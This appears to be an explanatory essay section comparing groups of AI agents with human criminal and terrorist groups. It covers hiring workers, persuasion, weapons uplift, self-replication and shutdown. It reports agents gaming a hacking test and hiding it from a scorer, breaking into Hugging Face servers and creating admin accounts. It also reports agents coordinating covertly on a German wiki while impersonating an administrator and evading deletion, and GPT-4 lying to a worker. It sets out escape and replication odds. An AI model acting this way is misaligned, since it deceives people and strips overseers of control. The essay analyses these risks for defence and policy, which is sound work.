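People join violent and criminal groups for reasons that last from one crime to the next and can lead to crimes they have not yet thought of. Conti's members wanted money, and could keep wanting more however much they made. The men who carried out the attacks of 11 September believed in a cause. The gang leader in Port-au-Prince wanted revenge for his child, and young men in street gangs often fight for status among people they will meet again the next day.

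The July agents had no use for a passing score beyond the test and nobody outside it to impress, and they would probably have left Hugging Face alone if their tasks had been solvable. Agents with such narrow aims are easier to satisfy than a terrorist network, since removing the impossible tasks might have been enough. However, they can be harder to deter. Many criminals fear prison, but there is little to threaten an agent with if it expects to stop running in an hour and believes it has already failed.

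Human groups also stay together for reasons that have little to do with their official aims. In *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), Marc Sageman found that friendship and family ties had drawn many members into the jihadist networks he studied. The political scientist Max Abrahms argued in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) that many people stay in terrorist organisations for the company of other members, which helps explain why such groups often change their demands instead of disbanding. If AI agents formed similar bonds, a group of them might adopt a new aim once it had achieved or given up its first.

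Morris, who studies how groups form norms and trust, thinks the July agents had begun to change from a swarm into a tribe. Members of a swarm, he says, react to their neighbours, as birds do in a flock. A tribe has a common culture, which in his account humans built by imitating their peers, then by copying admired members and making sacrifices for the group, and finally by preserving the ways of the past. He sees the same steps in the commands HOLD and VETO, in the agents that risked their own results, and in the digital signatures, though the agents took days over steps that took humans a very long time.

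The agents resembled a human community in some ways. Wijk and colleagues report that agents which found the board after 13 July adopted the signatures of earlier agents, so the custom outlasted the agents that invented it. But Morris reads too much into some of the records. He says the agents rewrote their history to look good to those who would judge them, as human communities do, when they were mostly trying to fool a scorer they imagined was checking their work. Several of the agents that made sacrifices believed they had already failed, and few agents are known to have adopted the signatures by 13 July.

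A tribe also gives its members an identity that they keep after the work is done. The July agents had no lasting memory to hold an identity, and each agent was gone when its run ended. They could leave behind notes and tools, which were useful to later agents because those agents also had a test to pass.

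## What agents can do in the physical world without bodies

Even if a group of agents formed a lasting harmful aim, they could act only by sending data over a network. They couldn't themselves carry a bag, stand guard on a street corner, mix chemicals or frighten anyone by walking into a shop. They could have a physical effect only if a machine carried out their commands or a person did what they asked.

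Agents without bodies can't act physically themselves, but what they do can still have physical consequences. A gang leader in prison can have a rival beaten if people outside still take his orders over a smuggled phone. Agents would be in a similar position, except that they would start without his loyal members and frightening reputation.

### Which crimes need a body

Online fraud and extortion hardly require a body. Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes online fraud in *Organised crime online* as one of the fastest-growing parts of organised crime, and expects automation and AI to make it grow further.

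Some human fraud groups use force, but largely against their own workers. The scam compounds of South-East Asia need walls and guards because many of the people who write the messages are held captive. AI agents would not need to be guarded, so they could defraud the same victims without the most violent part of the business.

Agents can also put pressure on people without threatening violence. Krook recounts a case in which an agent published "a personalized hit piece" about a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

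Online extortion can contribute to deaths. In June 2024, a ransomware group attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a test result during the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

An attacker doesn't need a body to sabotage a machine if it can reach the machine's controls over a network. If the controls have no outside connection, a person usually has to enter the site.

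Violence requires a person at the scene, and holding territory requires people there every day. A gang that collects protection money, for example, has to come back week after week. Agents might find someone to run a single errand, but keeping people in a district every night would be much harder.

Weapons made from dangerous materials require the longest physical work. A person has to obtain, store and work with the materials, often for months, without an accident or a suspicious neighbour ending the project.

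### Hiring people

Agents could pay people to do physical tasks for them. Krook argues that agents could soon act as "criminal masterminds" by hiring workers through job sites such as Fiverr and Upwork and giving each worker a small part of a crime. He thinks earlier researchers were wrong to assume that agents would need advanced robots to commit physical crimes.

Krook describes three scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. For example, an agent told to make a lot of money starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to set up the company and run its meetings. In the second, nobody can identify the user, so nobody can tell whether the user wanted the crime. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire workers, who receive their orders through several layers. Krook also adds cases in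 which a user deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards or a group of users shares responsibility for the instructions.

In every version, the worker's guilt depends mainly on what the worker knew. Lawyers call a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an *innocent agent*. Krook's example is an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

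Workers are less likely to realize they are helping with a crime if it is divided into small jobs. The operators of GTG-1002 deceived Claude this way, giving each instance a task that looked legitimate on its own, and agents could do the same to people. A worker who photographs a building or delivers a parcel may suspect nothing. There is also some evidence that a model will lie to a worker when the truth would hinder its task. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, with a researcher relaying the messages. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

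Jobs are harder to disguise the closer they are to the harm, but it can be done. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. He died, and both women said they had thought they were filming a prank. But their handlers had met them in person, paid them for earlier pranks and brought the poison to the airport. An AI agent would need other people to do most of that.

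Krook's scenarios are hypothetical, and his main evidence that such hiring has begun is RentAHuman, a website where agents can advertise jobs for people. The jobs have included taking a photograph, tasting food, attending a meeting and judging the quality of a high school in Haiti. In February 2026 one agent advertised for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

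The site shows that programmers can connect agents to a labour market fairly easily. It is much weaker evidence of what agents would do there, because the agents Krook described were passing on tasks their users had given them. An advertisement also doesn't prove that anyone did the job. Krook calls the site a prototype, says it is unclear how it is run and funded, and notes that some users consider it a scam. The site also doesn't test whether workers would accept a job that looked suspicious.

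### Violence ordered online

People already hire strangers over the internet to hurt others, which Europol calls "violence as a service". *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes how young people carry out threats, assaults or killings for a fee, often on instructions sent online by someone far away. The distance protects the criminal network from the police.

Europol identifies four roles in violence-as-a-service: an instigator who wants the attack, a recruiter, an enabler who helps with practical matters, and a perpetrator. The instigator is usually in another country, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. Europol's Andy Kraag told Dutch television that recruiters advertise in chat groups on Snapchat, TikTok and gaming platforms, and that recruits of 13 or 14 are not unusual. NL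 Times reports that investigators found 14,000 accounts with such advertisements in a single year.

A recruit needs no earlier connection to the people involved. Global Initiative's *Child soldiers of Europe* describes a gunman brought to Hamburg for one shooting who apparently had no links to the city's criminals. Krook's hired workers may not know what they are part of, but these recruits know they have agreed to hurt someone, so whoever orders the attack doesn't have to deceive them. The organizer only has to make the offer to enough people to find the few who will accept, and agents can message a great many people very cheaply.

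This is the best evidence that a group of agents without bodies could cause violence. A teenager who takes orders from an anonymous account might not notice or care whether a person was running it.

But the organisers in these cases were people, and they had local help. Kraag says that a "fixer" gets involved once the recruiter has found a child. Criminal networks can also supply weapons, and a recruit who takes the money and disappears may fear retaliation from their members. Agents would have to buy that help from criminals, who might cheat them, or control the recruit in some other way, such as by threatening to send the messages to the police.

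Europol and eight countries set up a taskforce against violence-as-a-service networks in April 2025. In its first six months it arrested 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and 6 instigators, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. Instigators made up only 3% of the arrests, which suggests that distance protects them for a time. But there are probably also fewer of them to catch, since one instigator can order many attacks.

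Europol's taskforce made 280 arrests in its first year, according to Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five more people suspected of organising attacks or recruiting for them. One of the five, a man in his twenties arrested in Paris, was among the taskforce's most wanted, according to The Brussels Times. Police can't arrest an AI agent, but they can trace the messages and payments a recruit received to the accounts and computers that sent them.

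### An organised burglary, role by role

Burglary illustrates how much of the work agents could delegate to people in an ordinary crime, and where those people might fail to do their part. The table lists the roles in a simplified burglary.

| Role | Needs a body? | Could agents hire someone? | Where that person might refuse or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | No | No need | Does not apply |
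| Scout | Usually | Yes, perhaps without the person knowing why | When the questions make the purpose obvious |
| Burglar | Yes | Only someone who knows it is a crime | On hearing the offer, at the door, or after an arrest |
| Lookout | Yes | Yes, but the person would probably guess | On realising what they are watching for |
| Driver | Yes | Yes, perhaps without the person knowing why | On seeing the passengers or the goods |
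| Buyer of stolen goods | Yes | An existing criminal, more likely than a new recruit | On hearing from a seller nobody can vouch for |
| Paymaster | No | No need | Does not apply |

Agents could fill two of the seven roles themselves. They could perhaps fill two more with people who didn't know what was going on, but the burglar would have to know. Refusals would do little damage because agents could ask somebody else, but a single report to the police could end the plan.

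Suppose each person the agents approach has a 5% chance of reporting them. If five people fill the five roles straight away, the chance that nobody reports is:

*0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77*

If the agents have to approach 20 people to fill those roles, it falls to:

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

The 5% figure is invented, and people's decisions would not be independent. But the calculation shows why agents can't make up for reluctant recruits just by asking more people. Human gangs have the same problem when they recruit strangers.

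After the burglary, the agents would also have to get the jewellery from the burglar they hired. If a thief keeps the goods, a gang leader can send someone to get them back, but agents would have to hire a second person, who might also keep them. Agents are therefore better suited to crimes where the money arrives electronically, or where they want something destroyed and don't need to collect anything.

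### Persuading people

Agents without money could still talk people into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, and the researchers measured how much further the persuaders moved people's ratings.

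The human persuaders had a financial incentive to do well. The top tenth of the ordinary people each earned £10, and the best in the other groups could win up to £1,000. One group was selected through a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the proposals themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

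| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they put more facts in their messages, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

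The AI lost its whole lead when the researchers limited it to roughly human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With messages of about 55 words and similar delays, it did as well as the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. That number fell from about 37 to 12 under the length limit. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders had made things up.

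In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after they discussed a policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about the charity four or five months earlier gave it no more of a new £1 bonus than the comparison group did.

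It would matter little to a fraudster that the effect fades, because a victim has to believe the story only until the money is gone. The results are a good reason to expect agents to be effective at fraud, and perhaps at persuading an employee to hand over a password. Recruiting someone to a cause that could send them to prison takes much longer. Agents could talk to a recruit every day, which might stop the effect from fading, but the researchers did not test repeated conversations.

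The stakes were also tiny. Giving a stranger's pound to a famous charity is legal and pleasant, unlike hiding a package or hurting someone. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and many people would never spend 14 minutes reading long messages from a stranger. Recruiters for violent groups often approach friends and relatives who already trust them, an advantage the experiments left out. Each conversation also involved only one AI, so the results don't show whether several agents working on the same person would do better.

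### Connected machines

Agents don't need a human helper if they can take control of a machine that already does physical work. Human hackers have done this several times. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In 2017, attackers broke into a safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant, designed to prevent explosions and leaks of poisonous gas. This caused the plant to shut down, and nobody was hurt.

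A flaw in one product can also expose every copy of it. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, with his agreement. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker who controlled the software in a million cars might not need a person in each one, which no gang could provide. Agents' lack of bodies would matter least in this kind of attack, which could also do the most harm.

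Such attacks are hard to carry out, however. The attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia had to learn how particular equipment worked, and investigators have linked both attacks to states. Causing serious damage usually requires getting past safety devices designed to prevent it, some of which have no network connection. Having bodies also helps the defenders. The Ukrainian companies restored power by sending staff to work the substation switches by hand.

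Some targets are much easier to break into. In December 2025, American agencies and their allies warned in *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* that activists with limited skill were getting into poorly protected industrial controls and had sometimes caused physical damage. Agents that can break into 41 of Hugging Face's servers could probably get into some of these systems too. No known attack by a group of agents has yet damaged industrial equipment, so the evidence for this danger comes from what people have done with similar access and from the agents' skill at breaking in.

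Agents could also cause an accident with equipment that somebody had deliberately given them. In a 2025 essay, three researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, imagined a group of agents running an experiment with dangerous germs. The agents operate the laboratory equipment but fail to coordinate on the safety rules, and the germs escape, though none of the agents intends harm. They don't need to break in or hire a worker, because the laboratory's owner has given them control of the equipment.

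For now, drones and robots mostly extend what people can do rather than give AI agents a substitute for a body. Mexican cartels' drone attacks, which reached 260 in the first half of 2023, depended on human skill. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the attacks had begun to rise before then. Even a drone that flies itself needs someone to charge, load and repair it.

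An agent that took over a robot could do only what that robot was capable of, and only where the robot was. A warehouse robot can injure a worker or wreck stock, but it can't leave the warehouse to commit a crime elsewhere. This limit will weaken as companies build more capable robots and put them in more homes and streets, particularly if one company's software controls many of them.

### Weapons and laboratory skill

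AI models can supply a lot of the knowledge needed for a biological or chemical weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help also gives beginners the skill to do difficult laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day in a laboratory, alone and without training, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

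The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the difference was not significant. In the easiest of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, a gap that could also be due to chance.

The AI group did get further, with more of its members reaching each of 21 steps out of the 22 tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

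Participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures, but on one of the harder tasks they often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows the careful hand movements involved. By the end, participants with access to the models thought less of them, while those without access had become more convinced that the models would have helped.

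The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also well over a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes and guide beginners better. On the other hand, participants avoided much of the work that a real group would find difficult. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one complete project or hide what they were doing.

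Aum Shinrikyo had money, land, trained scientists and years to work, but its attempts to develop weapons still failed repeatedly. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* and found that the movement's biological weapons programme had caused no known deaths. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The movement had more success with chemical weapons and killed people with sarin in two cities, but accidents were frequent and its mass-production factory never worked properly.

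Danzig and colleagues blame many of these failures on a lack of *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Good advice might have prevented some of the others. A capable model could point out a factual mistake in a group's plan, but would find it harder to correct a clumsy technique it had never seen. AI might therefore have helped Aum more than it would help a group with fewer resources.

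A group of agents without such followers would have to hire the scientists, who would understand the danger better than most recruits and be more likely to ask what the work was for. Hiring beginners would avoid those questions, but the agents would then face the problem that participants had in the trial, and they also could not watch the work unless someone pointed a camera at it. Even in the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph, though doing so was free and might have helped.

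## Whether a group of agents could outlast attempts to stop it

Police can arrest the people a group of agents hires, but stopping the agents themselves requires cutting off the computers, accounts or money they run on. This can take a minute or be impossible, depending on who controls the computers.

### How human groups end

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) traced 648 terrorist groups that were active at some time between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, with members carrying on in other groups. The remaining 268 had ended.

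| How the group ended | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|
| It joined the political process | 43% |
| Police or intelligence services arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| It achieved its aims | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

Jones wrote in RAND's *U.S. Should Rethink* (2008) that police are especially effective because they are always present in a city and can gather information there. Armies did best against large, well-armed insurgent groups, according to a RAND research brief (2008).

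Researchers disagree about how much removing a leader helps to stop a group. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jenna Jordan studied 298 cases in which governments captured or killed a group's leader, and found that groups that lost a leader collapsed no more often than groups that did not. In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price followed 207 groups and found that losing a leader shortened a group's life. The effect was strongest in young groups and had disappeared by about the twentieth year. The findings differ partly because Jordan looked for a collapse within two years, while Price also counted groups that faded later.

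Criminal groups rarely enter politics, but they often regroup. After police seized the servers of the ransomware crew LockBit in February 2024, it had a new website running within a week, though its business suffered. Conti shut down in 2022 after someone leaked its internal messages, and many of its members moved to other crews. These groups' skills and contacts belong to their members, so they survive as long as enough members are free.

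### How agents stop

An agent's run usually ends when it submits its answer or reaches its limit on tokens or time. If the company that provides the model closes a customer's account, all the agents on that account stop, although the customer may open another under a false name. If the company withdraws the model, every instance running on the company's computers stops.

The July attack on Hugging Face faded mainly because runs ended, before anybody tried to stop the agents. OpenAI's shutdown a week later gives a better idea of what stopping a group involves. OpenAI says that in the first hours of 20 July its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked the hacking test from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July they had reported that all work on the research model and closely related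 models was shut down, and had locked away the *weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July they found one more version of the model still running and shut it down.

OpenAI therefore needed ten days from the first alert to find every running version of a model it had built, on computers it controlled. That is slow for a system the company could shut down directly. It is still faster than most police operations, and OpenAI didn't have to persuade a witness, wait for a court or find anyone in hiding. OpenAI had overlooked the leftover version, and it does not suggest that agents had hidden it.

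The first shutdown, in early July, had been much less thorough. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff cleared the agents' message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the software store, and the agents had a new board within days. Police would get a similar result if they cleared out a gang's meeting place without noticing the gang.

Terrorist groups most often end by joining politics, and there is a rough equivalent for agents. Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow goals were more likely to reach a settlement, and the July agents were only trying to get a passing score. They might have had no reason to organise if the test had let them report a task as impossible without losing marks, though OpenAI has not published a trial of this.

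### What agents gain from being software

Agents can work without rest. IST reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders over four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour, day and night. OpenAI has since used far larger groups for permitted work. Fetterman (2026) writes in *The Great Escape* that the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, took around 10,000 agents running at once for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as about 440 people work in a year. An agent's hour and a person's hour aren't worth the same, but no criminal group could hire on that scale for four days and then dismiss everyone.

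Copying also makes each member easy to replace, since a new instance starts with the same skills as the old one. But the new instance has to begin the work again unless it can find notes the old one left.

The agents that got back into OpenAI's software store on 19 July had such material to build on. But after the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face stopped, no agent restored the attack to its former strength, perhaps because the remaining agents had little left to gain from it.

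### What they lose

A group of agents can't hide and wait as a fugitive might, because agents can't do anything without compute. To keep running, the group has to pay for compute, steal it or rely on an owner who doesn't object.

Even small sums can be an obstacle. To publish its malicious package during one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account, which required a phone number. According to IST, it tried to get money for a number and failed. It then found a free email provider and registered another way, so the lack of money slowed it down without stopping it. A month's use of a server would have been harder to get for free.

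Copies also share their weaknesses. About 95% of the July attackers were instances of one model, so locking away its weights disabled nearly the whole group. Police have no comparable way to disable most of a human gang at once. A model's owner can also run it thousands of times in the same situation to learn what its copies tend to do. Anderson recommends that the owner use a different model to watch the agents, preferably one from another family, because a copy may share their faults.

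Finally, agents leave extensive records. Fetterman calls the activity of OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026 "fully traceable through public records", because the agents used public websites as makeshift storage. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University held a log of agents' requests for crime data, along with a user's access key. On the July message board, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but Wijk and colleagues saw none succeed.

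This advantage for investigators may not last. Fetterman notes that attackers who deliberately run groups of agents mostly use their own infrastructure, which leaves fewer public traces. Records also help only if somebody reads them, and outsiders found the largest public collection about two months after agents stopped adding to it.

### Two months on a German wiki

That collection was on DseWiki, the largely dormant programmers' wiki where OpenAI's agents traded answers. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found it in late August while looking for unauthorised activity by agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Reuters published their findings on 4 September. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, and later reports gave a figure of about 18,000 messages.

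The news agency dpa-AFX, in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, describes agents that were given online research tasks rather than a hacking test. The tasks ran over several rounds, with much less time after the first. Some agents received questions that others had already answered, so the agents used a German-language wiki to tell one another which questions to expect. They also created an account with almost the same name as one of the site's administrators and posted under it.

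In June the administrator began deleting the pages, but the agents wrote new ones faster than he could remove them. One agent noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and told the others about a backup page with a name near the end of the alphabet (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*).

A volunteer administrator spent weeks deleting pages without stopping the group, but it seems to have collapsed once OpenAI, which ran the agents, intervened. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found the messages and shut the agents down. They inferred this from the timing, and the runs could have ended for another reason. If they are right,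 a few people at OpenAI were able to stop the agents at once because they controlled the compute, whereas the administrator controlled only the wiki's pages.

It also means Stanciuc goes too far in saying that nobody noticed until late August. The administrator had noticed by June, and people at OpenAI probably had too. Reuters quoted unnamed employees as saying that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and later confirmed that the agents were its own. It said in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had considered the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

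Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers began searching for more sites within hours of the Reuters story. Fortune put the number of additional sites found at 12. On a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

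Maurice Chiodo, who read some of the wiki messages, told Reuters that they resembled an "underground network". Like such a network, the agents moved their messages when someone deleted them. But about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and members of a human underground don't usually reveal their employer. The sites also may not have belonged to one organisation. Agents with similar training and tasks might have had the same idea in several places, in which case deleting one board wouldn't prevent the next.

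### Whether agents could copy themselves elsewhere

All these agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Anthony Aguirre worries that agents could move to hardware that no AI company controls and, as he told Gulf News, spread from there by hacking more machines. Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet depends on something similar.

AISI has tested whether models have the skills to replicate themselves. *RepliBench* (Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into four parts: getting resources such as money, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. Its 86 tasks take place in controlled settings so that nothing escapes. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent computers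 from cloud companies and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported that the success rate on such tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. This is a very fast improvement, but it doesn't mean that a model has a 60% chance of escaping, because an escape requires every part to work. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance at each of the four parts:

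*chance of completing all four = 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13*

If 20 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is much higher:

*1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰ ≈ 0.94*

Both calculations are only illustrations. Copies of a model tend to fail in the same places, so the chance of success over 20 attempts would be lower than the second figure. Real companies also have stronger protections for their weights than the simpler tests include, and defenders might notice the early failures.

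Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported a more alarming result in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). Two openly available models made a working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But those models already had access to their own weights and copied them on the same machine, which avoids most of what would make an escape difficult. This study and AISI's figures also predate the models in the July attack, which were better at breaking into systems than any model available in 2024.

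AISI's results provide part of the evidence that John Thickstun said would make him worry more, but they cover only separate skills in artificial settings. He feared that if a model could replicate, someone might shut it down in one place only for it to reappear in Russia, out of reach.

Thickstun's objection that the best models need massive data centres is truer of training a model than of running one. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that anyone can download, fits on a single server with eight processors of a kind common in data centres. Its files total roughly 700 gigabytes and would take about an hour and a half to send over a fast, one-gigabit-per-second connection. The leading companies' own models may be larger, and a thousand agents would need many servers. Still, a small part of a data centre would be enough for a group merely to survive.

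AI agents would struggle much more than a computer worm to stay on ordinary computers. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of home and office machines and remained on many of them for years because it was tiny and had little noticeable effect on them. A capable language model would be far too large for most of those machines and would slow down the rest. Agents evading a shutdown would have to look for rented or poorly guarded servers, whose owners could notice the extra use on their bills.

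### The cost of 1,000 agents for a month

The size of those bills would depend on how much the agents work. Suppose that 1,000 agents run continuously for 30 days, and each writes a million tokens a day, or about 12 a second. Each agent takes 2,000 turns a day, and in each turn it rereads 100,000 tokens of its earlier work and reads 1,000 new ones. Providers charge much less per token for text that the model has recently processed, but the agents reread so much that rereading still makes up most of the bill.

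The table uses OpenAI's published prices for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 and DeepSeek's for its V3.2 model later that year.

| Cost per agent per day | Tokens | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1 million | $10.00 | $0.42 |
| Rereading earlier work | 200 million | $25.00 | $5.60 |
| Reading new material | 2 million | $2.50 | $0.56 |
| Total | 203 million | $37.50 | $6.58 |
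| *1,000 agents for 30 days* | | *$1,125,000* | *$197,400* |

Newer models have different prices, and agents that often wait for one another would cost less. But the total is plausible compared with actual spending. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days to analyse the July transcripts, which would come to about $2 million a month at the same pace.

For comparison, people who have studied Conti's leaked messages estimate that the group had roughly 60 to 100 salaried staff, most of them earning $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Paying 80 people $1,800 each would cost $144,000 a month. The agents would cost about eight times as much at GPT-5's prices and about 1.4 times as much at DeepSeek's, though each agent would cost less than a member of staff and work around the clock.

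Conti collected more than $150 million in ransoms in about two years, or over $6 million a month, so it could have afforded either bill. A street gang or a lone hacker probably could not. Agents acting without a human backer would start with no money and would have to earn or steal over $6,000 a day even at the lower price. Ten agents, however, would cost only about $2,000 a month at DeepSeek's prices, which somebody's company card might cover for a while without anyone questioning the charge.

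The need for money therefore limits a group's size more than its survival. Investigators can also trace the payments, since providers record who paid for each account. That doesn't help when the agents run on hacked cloud accounts, because the victim pays.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI could end the July group because it had the only copies of the research model. It could not have done this with an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer can stop offering the files, but it can't delete copies others have already downloaded, and people who run those copies on their own computers don't have an account it could close.

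In 2023, Meta meant to share its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people who had already downloaded them kept passing them on. The engineer who withdrew ARTEX in October 2026 had the same problem with his tool.

Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. Anderson points out that they rely mainly on their training to refuse harmful requests, and users can often undo that training. When the agents run on a user's own machine, nobody is reading the transcripts to see what they do. OpenAI expects that many models outside its control, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those in the July attack.

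Compute is then the main thing left to cut off. The police can seize a server, and a cloud company can close an account that breaks its rules, without the model developer's help. But they need to know which machines to look for, and the machines have to be in a country where they or their partners can act. A person who keeps a copy of the weights can start again on new hardware the next day, so stopping such a group for good would usually mean finding that person.

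### Deterring owners and users

Threats work on people who expect to suffer if they are caught. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which can be put simply:

*crime pays if gain > chance of punishment × cost of punishment*

A longer sentence or better policing raises the right-hand side. But an agent loses almost nothing by being punished, because it has no savings to forfeit and no years to spend in prison, and its run may be over before anyone investigates.

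The July agents did respond to one kind of penalty, the disqualification they expected for cheating. But they responded by trying to fool the check rather than going back to honest work, which they thought couldn't succeed. People also hide crimes from the police, but most of them can choose not to commit one.

Ordinary deterrence still works on people who use agents to commit crimes, as long as the police can identify and reach them. It works much less well on hackers protected by a government, such as the operators of GTG-1002. Agents may weaken deterrence further by letting one person do the work of many, which leaves fewer accomplices for the police to persuade to cooperate.

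Companies that own models have much to lose, including customers and the freedom to operate. After the July attack, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and a US House committee asked for a briefing, according to IST. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days, and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission told journalists that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but refused to give the date.

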